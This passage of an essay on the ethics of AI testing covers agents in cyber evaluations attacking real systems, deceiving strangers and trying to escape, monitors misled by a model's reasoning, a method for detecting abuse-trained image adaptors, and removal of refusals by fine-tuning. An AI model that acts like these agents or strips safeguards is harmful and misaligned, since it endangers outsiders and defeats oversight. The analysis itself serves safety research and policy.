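All four tests came from Irregular, a company that builds such exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. OpenAI had a similar case with Irregular, in which a model attacked a real website whose address matched that of a fictional target. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to one fault in one scenario. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario.

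Anthropic's incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate isn't comparable to AISI's 8%, because most of Anthropic's runs took place under different conditions, but Anthropic's incidents did more damage. Even a low rate can still lead to harmful incidents when a company runs tests by the hundred thousand.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic now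 blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection.

Other companies have had incidents too. Kumari writes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that one involving Meta's Muse Spark exposed similar weaknesses in testing environments and access controls. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Google among the companies that have disclosed undesired behaviour by agents.

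### Whether these were tests of public models

A defender of the norm could reply that none of the models tested had been released. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations, and AISI used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without classifiers, which the public could not get. Anthropic's four incidents happened in tests it runs before release.

This is a good reply for closed models. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which it sells to the public, would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. A university researcher who tests Fable 5 through the ordinary service therefore has some protection that AISI had deliberately removed. But if she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, the only filters are those she installs. Open-weight agents may not yet be as persistent as Mythos 5, but that could change within months.

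The incidents also weaken the promise to create no harmful artefact. Staff wrote neither the malicious package in Anthropic's tests nor the malicious code in AISI's, but the agents produced both and put them online themselves. In the earlier cases, a researcher could decide whether to keep or publish a harmful output.

### People who never agreed to take part

Neither the maintainer in AISI's test nor the forum users whom Kilcher's bots deceived knew they were part of a test. Kilcher deceived people on purpose, while AISI did not foresee that its agents would. This matters a great deal when deciding whom to blame, but it made no difference to the maintainer. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", though AISI had chosen to connect its agents to the internet.

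A test can also harm people without their finding out. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic told them within days of finding the evidence, but the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The victims of the January incident can't have heard from Anthropic until at least six months later, and until then they had no reason to change a stolen password or warn their customers.

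The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests that whether an agent identified its targets as real may affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision, though it wouldn't settle any legal question of intent. It seems fairly clear that testers who now give a capable agent unmonitored internet access can foresee that it might act on real systems.

### Containment

Since August, testers have taken on or proposed several duties, the most basic of which is isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run the tests without internet access by default. The test environment should connect only to the model itself, and the tester should check this before every evaluation. The tester should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under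 close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. AISI promised in August to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that by October, open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* goes further and reports that AISI will run future evaluations without the internet. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

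Both organisations also want testers to confirm that a task has a legitimate solution, since agents that can't find one tend to try other means. Anthropic wants every prompt to state which systems are in bounds, and to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left the connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

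Instructions are weak protection on their own. The original Mythos 5 run lasted almost 1,900 steps. When Anthropic replayed parts of it with a reminder of what was in bounds, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three steps earlier.

Live monitoring addresses behaviour that isolation and instructions fail to prevent. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In its tests, such monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. A tester who only reads the logs days later may therefore be misled as well as too late to intervene.

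Testers also paused some of their work. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and had resumed internal and external ones by the end of August. It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused when it reported. AISI temporarily cut off its staff's access to the most capable models.

A large organisation can fulfil these duties more easily than two people in a university department, but isolation doesn't have to be expensive. The fraud researcher could give her agent a mail server that doesn't deliver its messages to anyone, and have a second model play the pensioner.

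### Telling people what happened

AISI notified GitHub, which helped remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users they had contacted. AISI then published its report a week after the alert. It has since begun to audit its past evaluations, and iTnews reports that it had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts by early August. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts. It also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. The agreement allows METR to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and hear confidential information from employees.

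Testers can disclose a fault quickly only if they know which tests it affected. SC Media's commentary argues that customers should be able to find out, months after a test, whether a fault in the tester's equipment affected it. Testers would have to record the configuration used for each run. This seems a modest demand, and such records might have allowed the victims of the January incident to be told sooner.

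On 16 October, three American agencies responsible for technical standards and cybersecurity published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarises them ("SI" stands for super intelligence). The agencies recommend that agents reach only the network addresses on an approved list, and that training or testing start or resume only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. They also recommend that organisations share incidents and near misses with the government and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible. Reporting duties that already exist in law still apply.

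Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November that much of the testing still took place inside AI developers. Outsiders therefore depend largely on these companies to notice incidents and admit them.

### Better in a test than in use

AISI calls this "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". If a model will deceive strangers to finish a task, it is better that a government tester finds out before thousands of businesses give the same model their passwords. Anthropic had not learned from its own pre-release checks that the problem was this severe, and the incidents led the company to add tests for it. A completely sealed test may also underestimate what an attacker with an internet connection could do, which is another form of under-elicitation.

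But AISI did not need a real maintainer to learn most of what it did. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) described simulations that recreated the incident. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even when it said, in response to a direct question, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in AISI's transcript, and Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

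Recreating an incident is easier than anticipating it. Anthropic admits that it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its bounds. A simulated attack is also easier to dismiss, because a model's claim that nobody involved is real would be correct. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Testers who follow this advice have less need for real targets.

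Some tests may still need the real internet. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA sin convertir a terceros en parte* reports a proposal to test in stages, first on simulated networks, then on monitored ones with authorised targets and decoy data. Agents would reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, with human approval, and only if the systems were on an explicit list. The argument that it is better to find such behaviour in a test could justify that last stage, but it doesn't excuse AISI for leaving the connection open with nobody watching the runs, or Anthropic for failing to check that its tests were isolated.

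## Child abuse imagery, where producing a test output is a crime

A tester can keep an AI agent from harming strangers by cutting it off from the internet. Isolation doesn't solve the problem for a researcher testing whether an image model refuses to produce child sexual abuse imagery, because such an image is illegal even if it never leaves her computer. If the model complies with her request, she has created the kind of image she wanted to prevent.

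Two partial solutions appeared in 2026. American researchers published a method for recognising models trained on abuse imagery, without generating any pictures. The UK passed a law that allows ministers to give approved testers a defence against prosecution.

### An ordinary test that the law rules out

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluation without Generation* that trying to generate child abuse imagery is illegal in the United States and several other jurisdictions, regardless of intent or whether the attempt succeeds. The team comes from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, a child safety charity. They cite another paper on AI evaluation for this, not a statute, so the claim is better evidence of how researchers understand the law than of the law's exact limits.

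The British position is better documented. According to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 in 1994 to cover "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs, however they were made. The law therefore covered realistic AI images decades before the technology existed. A 2009 Act covers some images that are obviously artificial. A lawyer quoted in the article says it may be unclear which offence applies to a very realistic image that still looks slightly synthetic, but this uncertainty doesn't protect a researcher much, since either offence could apply to her.

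The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) states that criminal liability prevents developers from testing whether their models can generate child abuse imagery. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) is a little more cautious, and describes companies as "legally blocked" or facing "significant legal risk". A company's lawyers would probably give the same advice in either case.

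Chat models raise a similar problem. In the UK it is a crime to possess an item that contains advice on sexually abusing children, which the police call a paedophile manual. If a chat model gives such advice during a test, the researcher could commit this crime by saving the log.

The usual defences of testing a released model don't work here. The offence doesn't depend on whether the model was already public, or on whether one more picture on a locked computer adds any risk. There are good reasons for the law to be this strict. Offenders use AI to make pictures of real children, including children they know and past victims whose photographs are still in circulation. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) mentions a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. A test picture of one of those children would also wrong that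 child, even if the tester meant well.

This strictness prevents developers from checking whether their safeguards work, and the need for such checks is growing. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity allowed to search for this material, assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025. Reports of AI-related abuse material rose from about 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025, according to the research institute Childlight, whose data director cautions that better detection may explain some of the increase.

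### Recognising an adaptor by its response to noise

Suriyakumar and colleagues wanted to help sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face find adaptors trained on abuse imagery among their uploads. A site can't legally test a suspicious adaptor by generating pictures with it, and can't rely on its name and description because an offender has good reason to lie in them. An earlier method checks adaptors without generating images, but it requires a few example pictures of whatever the adaptor might depict, and in this case those examples are illegal.

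Their method, Gaussian probing, relies on the way most image generators work. A diffusion model starts with random noise, like the static on an old television, and removes a little of it at each of many steps, usually guided by a written prompt. A final stage then turns the result into a picture that a person can see. Gaussian probing stops before that stage:

1. The auditor applies the adaptor to a copy of the original model.
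2. She gives the model random noise and no prompt. Every adaptor gets the same noise, so that any difference in the response comes from the adaptor.
3. As the model works through 30 steps, she records its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally, at a few chosen layers.
4. She repeats this with more samples of noise and averages the activations.
5. A classifier compares the averages with those of adaptors whose type is already known, and decides which type this one most resembles.

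In the simplest version, the average is

Φ = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ H(t, j)

where m is the number of noise samples, T is the number of steps, and H(t, j) is the list of activations at step t for sample j. The result is a list of numbers that is much shorter than the model's list of parameters. The classifier is simple too. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to get a score for each type of adaptor, and picks the type with the highest score.

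Suppose one adaptor was trained on photographs of bread and another on photographs of cars. Even without a prompt, the first will tend to push the noise towards bread and the second towards cars, so their activations will differ. A classifier trained on several hundred adaptors of each kind can then sort a new one without anyone seeing an image.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also explain why this should work better than looking at the adaptor's numbers directly. For a small adaptor, the shift in the activations is roughly

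H(Δ) − H(0) ≈ J × Δ

where Δ is the list of changes that the adaptor makes to the parameters and J measures how sensitive the activations are to each change. A change that barely affects the model's computation therefore has little effect on the average. A classifier that reads the raw numbers gives such changes as much attention as those that matter.

The legal argument for the method depends on using random noise as well as on leaving out the last stage. Other researchers have developed techniques that adjust the noise to separate two kinds of model as clearly as possible. Suriyakumar and colleagues decided not to use them, because the adjusted noise might come close to producing abuse imagery, and choosing it might count as intending to do so. Random noise is safer because nobody has chosen it to produce a particular result.

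### Testing the method on legal material

Before trying the method on abuse-trained adaptors, the team tested it on legal material. They trained about 1,000 adaptors on adult pornography and another 1,000 on ordinary images such as landscapes, people and art. They varied the training settings at random so that a classifier couldn't tell the two groups apart by their settings alone.

The main question was whether a classifier had learned to recognise adult content or only particular collections of pictures. The team tested this by leaving entire collections out of the training and running the classifier on adaptors made from them. Gaussian probing did well, but on two of the three image models a classifier using the raw numbers did even better. Further tests suggested that this classifier was partly recognising the collections, since the raw numbers could also be used to tell two collections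 of ordinary images apart. On those two models, Gaussian probing was close to guessing when both collections were of the same kind, and did well only when one was adult and the other was not.

This difference mattered when the team turned to adaptors from Civitai. The two methods were almost equally good at telling adult from ordinary adaptors. Gaussian probing scored 0.924 and the raw numbers 0.920, where 1 means the classifier always ranks an adult adaptor above an ordinary one and 0.5 is guesswork. But Civitai's adult adaptors tended to make larger changes to the model, and the raw-number classifier apparently relied on size. When the team made the changes in all the test adaptors equally large, the raw-number classifier's score fell to 0.832, while the score for Gaussian probing rose slightly to 0.943. An offender could disguise an adaptor in the same way, so the result is a strong point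 in favour of Gaussian probing. This is only one disguise, though, and Suriyakumar and colleagues say much more work on evasion is needed. They ask anyone who finds a way around the method to tell them first and publish after they have fixed it.

### Perfect recall on small samples

The team then tested adaptors that offenders had trained on child abuse imagery. Unnamed "authorized entities" held the adaptors, and the researchers say they never possessed them or any of the imagery. Presumably the entities ran the team's program on their own computers and sent back only the numbers.

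The classifier had to sort adaptors into ordinary, adult and abuse-trained. It recognised every abuse-trained one, so its recall, the share of harmful adaptors that it caught, was 100%. The samples were small, however, and a perfect score on a small sample is compatible with a fair number of misses in practice. If the true recall is r, the chance of catching all n adaptors in a sample is rⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a lower bound:

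r = 0.05^(1/n)

If the true recall were any lower than this, a perfect score would have been less than 5% likely.

| Image model | Abuse-trained adaptors | Caught | Lower bound on recall | Noise samples per adaptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 85% | 512 |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | 92% | 512 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 96% | 4 |

For Stable Diffusion 1.5, then, the method might miss about one harmful adaptor in seven and still have had a reasonable chance of a perfect score. For FLUX.1-dev, it probably misses no more than one in 25. That is impressive given that computing and security limits allowed only four samples of noise.

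These bounds assume that the adaptors were a random sample of those in circulation, which is doubtful. If one offender made ten of the 18, the classifier may have learned to recognise his habits, and the sample is effectively smaller. The harmful adaptors also came from a different source than the ordinary and adult ones, which came from Civitai. Any other difference between the two sources would have made the adaptors easier to tell apart. The team could rule out this kind of shortcut for adult content because they had trained those adaptors themselves, which they couldn't do for abuse imagery without committing a crime.

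Outsiders can't check any of this, because Suriyakumar and colleagues don't say who held the adaptors, how anyone verified them or where they came from. The secrecy is justified, since those details could help someone find the models, but readers have to trust the team, as they have to trust SecureBio about its virology questions. The team presents the result only as evidence that the three types can be separated in these data, not that detection would be near-perfect on a working site.

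The method is also narrower than the paper's title might suggest, because it looks only for adaptors trained directly on abuse imagery. It doesn't cover harmful abilities that arise when users combine several models, and it hasn't been shown to work on complete models. A developer can't yet use it to find out whether a new general-purpose image model could produce abuse imagery.

### A thousand false alarms

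A site also needs to know how often the classifier wrongly labels an adaptor as abuse-trained, and the paper contradicts itself on this. According to the main text, these false alarms were most common for FLUX.1-dev, at 4.21% of ordinary adaptors and 1.90% of adult ones. The caption to the chart of error rates gives between 2% and 4% for adult adaptors, and under 1% for ordinary ones for the two older models. If the caption is right about adult adaptors, FLUX.1-dev can't have had the highest rate for them.

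The discrepancy matters because Suriyakumar and colleagues treat a flag on an ordinary adaptor as a mistake but think a flag on an adult one may be correct, since its maker could have included abuse imagery in the training data without saying so. If the 4% refers to adult adaptors, some of those flags may not have been false alarms.

Even a low rate of false alarms produces a lot of them on a large site. Suppose users upload 100,000 adaptors, of which 100 are abuse-trained, and the classifier catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 999 innocent adaptors, so only 100 of the 1,099 flags will be correct:

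100 / (100 + 999) ≈ 9%

If it flagged 4.21% of the innocent adaptors, as it did with ordinary ones for FLUX.1-dev, only about 2% of the flags would be correct. The 100 harmful uploads are an invented figure, and nobody knows the real one. If harmful uploads are rarer than that, the share of correct flags would be lower.

A test with 9% precision is still useful. It reduces the number of adaptors that someone must look at from 100,000 to about 1,100, and harmful ones are about 90 times as common in that smaller group as in the full set. But it would be a terrible basis for automatic punishment, because ten of every eleven people flagged would be innocent of a serious crime. The site could use the flags to delay publication while a person checks the adaptor's description, example images and uploader.

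That person can't run the adaptor to settle the matter. If the other evidence is unclear, the site may have to risk either removing an innocent upload or publishing a harmful one. A short delay or even a mistaken removal does little damage compared with an abuse model that thousands of people can download. It therefore seems right to err on the side of removal, as long as the site doesn't treat removal as proof of guilt and allows the uploader to appeal.

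### Training adult adaptors and promising to delete them

Suriyakumar and colleagues broke the evaluation-only norm by training about 1,000 adult-content adaptors. Legal pornography isn't harmful in the way abuse imagery is, and Civitai already offered many such adaptors. But their training images came from the internet, where people sometimes post sexual images of others without permission. They used Thorn's software to remove suspected child abuse imagery, but they admit that images of adults who hadn't consented may have remained, and that using these could harm the people in them again.

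They could have reduced this problem by using only adaptors from Civitai, as they did in part of the study. But they couldn't have been sure what strangers had used to train those adaptors, so they couldn't have shown that the classifier recognised adult content in general rather than particular collections. That finding is the main reason to believe the method might work on new adaptors trained on abuse imagery, so the training seems justified. Pictures of people who had agreed to this use would have been better, and the researchers call for more datasets of that kind.

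They promise to delete the adult datasets and the adaptors trained on them when the paper is published. This is sensible, because the study will no longer need them and any copy could leak. Keeping them until then also meant the team could run new experiments to answer reviewers' questions.

Deletion is hard to verify because a research group may have copies in backups, on a shared computing cluster and on a former student's laptop. Where the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets courts order offenders to delete intimate images, it counts something as deleted only if it cannot be recovered. Researchers could adopt the same standard, keep a list of every copy from the start, and ask someone outside the team to confirm that all the copies are gone.

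Deletion also makes the work harder to check. Another team could train new adaptors from similar collections, but couldn't examine the originals to see whether a mistake had affected the result. Keeping the averaged activations, which the promise doesn't cover, would partly solve this. Other researchers could use them to repeat the classification, and the activations can't produce pictures the way an adaptor can. The trained classifier must also be kept if sites are going to use it.

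Even perfect deletion only limits what can happen after the study. It doesn't undo the use of somebody's picture without her consent or affect the public collections the team copied from. It also wouldn't have excused training a model on abuse imagery, because the crime would already have been complete. For abuse imagery, the better approach is to leave the material with people already authorised to hold it and bring the test to them, as the team did with the abuse-trained adaptors. This works only for researchers who have such contacts, and a university team without a partner like Thorn would have found the same study very difficult.

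### The British offence of making or possessing a generator

The UK has long prohibited child abuse images, but the government said in a May 2026 factsheet that models specially adapted to make them were still legal. The new Act is meant to close this gap. It creates offences of making or adapting "a thing" for creating these images or making their creation easier, and of possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. The term covers programs, electronic information and services, so it includes adaptors. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and there are equivalent offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

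According to the factsheet, the offence will not criminalise ordinary AI developers. That fits the wording of the Act, which applies to something a person has "made or adapted" for this use. A general-purpose image model isn't made for it, even if a determined user can get illegal pictures out of it. The developer's legal risk comes mostly from the older laws, under which she could be prosecuted for the pictures her tests produce.

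The new offence restricts researchers much more than the evaluation-only norm does. The norm would stop a researcher from training an abuse model but would let her download one that somebody else had uploaded. Under the Act, knowingly having that model is an offence, even if she never runs it. She therefore cannot legally use the approach that let other researchers study thousands of altered chat models.

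The Act provides a defence for a person who received the generator without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time, and for someone who neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. Other defences cover the intelligence agencies, Ofcom, and people who help Ofcom regulate online services. The Act also protects anyone who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A researcher building a detector might well qualify for this last defence, but she would have to prove it as a defendant in a criminal trial, and few universities would approve a project on that basis.

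Parliament could have written a broader defence to the offence concerning image generators. The same Act lets a person accused of possessing pornographic images of strangulation defend herself by proving that she had a legitimate reason. The new Scottish offence of possessing a paedophile manual has a similar defence. Leaving this defence out for image generators makes it harder for an offender to pose as a researcher, but it also makes real researchers dependent on official permission.

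Hosting sites get more protection. A site doesn't commit the offence by storing a generator that a user uploaded if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. This could discourage screening, since a site that doesn't check its uploads won't find out what they are. It is also unclear whether a site would count as knowing what a file was if the file had been flagged by a method whose flags are right 9% of the time. Other rules may push sites to do more. On 16 November, Ofcom announced measures that will require many services to compare uploads with databases of known illegal images, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. But this technique only recognises material that somebody has already identified, so it would not catch a new adaptor.

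### Permission to test

The Act also allows a minister to create a defence for people the government has authorised to test technology. These testers could investigate whether somebody had made or adapted a model to create illegal material, or whether a general-purpose model could be used to create it. Gaussian probing doesn't yet serve the second purpose. An authorised charity could also run the adaptors a site's classifier had flagged to find out which flags were right.

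An earlier draft of the power covered only generators of child abuse images. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) explains that the government widened it to include other child abuse material, such as advice on grooming, as well as extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The Act now lists the offences to which a testing defence may apply, including possession of a paedophile manual, so the defence could protect someone who tests a chat model. Ministers can change the list with Parliament's approval.

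Since 29 June 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to make or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images of people, punishable by up to three years in prison. The testing defence does not cover this offence. It can cover a researcher who creates such an image with somebody else's tool, but a researcher who builds the tool would have to show that she took all reasonable steps to prevent anyone from using it on people without their consent. She would have a decent argument if she trained it only on pictures of volunteers and kept it on a secure computer.

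Most of the practical rules for granting permission are undecided. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology mentions AI developers and child protection organisations such as the IWF as possible recipients, and the Act would also allow ministers to authorise a university. Ministers may attach conditions to an authorisation, change or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. If the fees are high, a small research group may be unable to afford permission that a large company could easily pay for.

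Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations before they take effect. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the minister promised the Lords that testing would be subject to "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards". But Parliament doesn't have to approve individual authorisations to test. The Home Office compares granting them to an ordinary contractual or regulatory process, and argues that ministers must be able to act quickly as the technology and the testers change. That is reasonable, but the system would be easier to trust if the government published a list of testers and a summary of their conditions, which the Act doesn't require.

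The regulations may make it a crime to break the conditions, punishable by a fine. The penalty is lighter than five years in prison because it is meant for approved testers who fail to follow the rules. Someone who used her authorisation to collect abuse images for herself would presumably lose the defence and face prosecution for the original offence. The regulations will have to distinguish clearly between the two offences, so that a tester who forgets to encrypt a disk knows she hasn't committed a sex offence.

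Conditions will also have to cover the images that tests produce. A tester needs enough evidence to convince a developer that a safeguard failed, but she rarely needs to keep the image. She could record the request, the model version and an automatic classifier's result, then delete the image. This would also spare her coworkers from looking at it, which Kirk and colleagues would surely support. Testers could also produce fewer images by stopping as soon as a model fails, since a developer doesn't need many examples to know that a safeguard needs repair.

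### What was in force in 2026

The power to create the testing defence came into force on 29 June 2026, but the government doesn't appear to have made any regulations under it yet. Until it does, nobody can be authorised, and a company that tests whether its model can produce this imagery takes the same legal risk as before. The November 2025 announcement may have led some readers to think the problem was solved.

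The offence of making or possessing an image generator was also not yet in force in the UK as of 25 August 2026, according to the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. More of the Act has since taken effect. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that several new pornography offences began on 6 November, but doesn't mention image generators. A researcher would need to check whether the offence is now in force before obtaining or using an abuse-trained adaptor. Even if it were not, any picture she made with the adaptor would be illegal under the old law.

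If the offence takes effect before the testing regulations are ready, organisations that study such models will have to rely on the narrower defences, such as the one for preventing crime. It would be better for both to take effect on the same day.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

The Act lets developers ask for permission to test but doesn't require them to. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025) quotes Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, who welcomed the plan but said testing "cannot be optional". She wants the law to require AI developers to use the new provision, so that protection against child abuse becomes an essential part of designing a model. The IWF's chief executive, Kerry Smith, was more positive and said the change could be "a vital step" towards making AI products safe before release.

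Govender's argument is strong because a voluntary system will mostly attract developers who are already careful. A company that suspects its model would fail has a reason not to test it, since after a bad result it would have to delay the release or explain why it hadn't. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall if testers find a problem after release.

But requiring every developer to run these tests would also have a drawback that compulsory testing for, say, fraud would not. Each time a model failed, it could produce an illegal picture, perhaps one that resembles a real child. If hundreds of companies had to test, their teams would be making and handling such pictures, and some teams would be careless. Small developers might have nobody trained to do the work, and a few people might apply for the job to get access to the pictures.

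A law could avoid most of this by making developers responsible for having their models tested, while leaving the tests to a few specialist bodies. The IWF already has staff who are used to such material, and a body that tests many models would soon learn where safeguards usually fail. Developers could pay for the tests, and using an outside tester would reduce the conflict of interest in a company testing its own product. The specialists would need enough capacity to avoid delaying every release. They would also have to test altered versions of open-weight models, since offenders will remove the safeguards.

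## OpenAI's harmful fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out how dangerous an adversary could make it. This is probably the best argument for going beyond the evaluation-only norm. OpenAI made harmful models on purpose, but it did so while it could still cancel the release, to answer a question that testing the unaltered model couldn't.

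OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the reason. After the release, attackers could fine-tune the models and OpenAI could no longer intervene.

### How much a refusal hides

A month earlier, the research organisation FAR.AI had measured how badly tests of refusal-trained models can mislead. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested Meta's Llama 3 chat models before and after removing their refusals. They took each model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, which are proxies that models rarely refuse, and the share of 283 openly harmful questions about biological weapons that it was willing to answer. Then they multiplied the two:

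effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

A model that refuses every harmful question scores 0, even if it has the knowledge to answer. The safety gap is how much the score rises when someone removes the refusals. The table shows the results when Dombrowski and colleagues removed them by fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples. The scores and gaps are calculated from their rounded figures.

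| Llama 3 model | Accuracy as released | Compliance before | Compliance after | Score before | Score after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

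A tester who asked Meta's released version of the largest model the harmful questions would have found less than 4% of the capability that the fine-tuned copy showed. The model's accuracy was 85% before and after the fine-tuning, so Meta's safety training had taught it to refuse without removing its knowledge.

The gap roughly doubles between the smallest model and the largest, because the larger models contain more knowledge and comply more often once altered. But the 70-billion-parameter model has a smaller gap than the 8-billion one, because it already answered 18% of the harmful questions as released. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family complied with 74% of them as released, and harmful fine-tuning lowered its score. So the gap also depends on how well the developer trained the model to refuse.

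The score is rough. A model that complied with every request and guessed on every multiple-choice question would get 0.25, so the smallest Llama's 0.33 is less alarming than it looks. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may do worse on truly dangerous questions than on the proxies, which would make the score too high.

Testers who fine-tune a model can still underestimate its capabilities, because the fine-tuning itself can weaken the model. Dombrowski and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning made models worse at answering harmless trivia questions, and the smallest model fell from 80% to 58% on a measure of answer quality. When they instead edited the parameters directly, as makers of abliterated models do, the 8-billion-parameter model complied with 98% of the harmful questions and lost almost no quality.

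Fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 harmless examples raised its compliance to 86%, more than the harmful examples did. A researcher may therefore be able to measure the gap without harmful training data, but would still produce an altered model. Dombrowski and colleagues departed further from the norm by publishing their software for removing refusals. They also published 1,111 harmful questions on biology, chemistry and hacking, but withheld the answers to avoid an information hazard. The removal methods were already public, so the software probably adds little risk beyond making those methods easier to use.

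Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that leading developers of open-weight models tested their models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI published its study of gpt-oss the following month.

### The adversary OpenAI imagined

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, considered an adversary with skilled engineers, their own data and at least a million dollars for computing. This adversary couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further.

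They simulated this adversary using OpenAI's best training methods, mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for the results its trainers want. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without noticeably harming its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on capture-the-flag hacking exercises.

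Wallace and colleagues tested whether either version would reach the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model is High if it could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High, using a version of o3 without refusals for the biology tests. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from other companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see what its release would add to what people could already download.

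### Biology: close to o3

On OpenAI's four internal biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored lower than o3 on three and beat it by one point on the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. On four tests run with SecureBio, including the Virology Capabilities Test, it did about as well as o3 on average. Wallace and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the model underperforms o3, which is fair for the internal tests but slightly overstates the difference on SecureBio's.

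One internal test consists of long-answer questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The released gpt-oss scored 0 on it because it refused every question. The fine-tuned version exceeded the approximate expert score of 20%. But it was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had trained it specifically for that.

They also report that most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. A researcher who removed the refusals from a copy of gpt-oss and gave it web access might therefore have found much of the same danger without training the model specifically on biology. Before the release, only OpenAI could have made such a copy.

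The other open-weight models were not far behind:

- Kimi K2 was about level with the fine-tuned gpt-oss on tacit knowledge.
- DeepSeek R1 was slightly behind on protocols in OpenAI's tests, and 3 to 5 points behind on SecureBio's, where it also had a browser.
- All three open-weight models were within the margin of error on the long answers.
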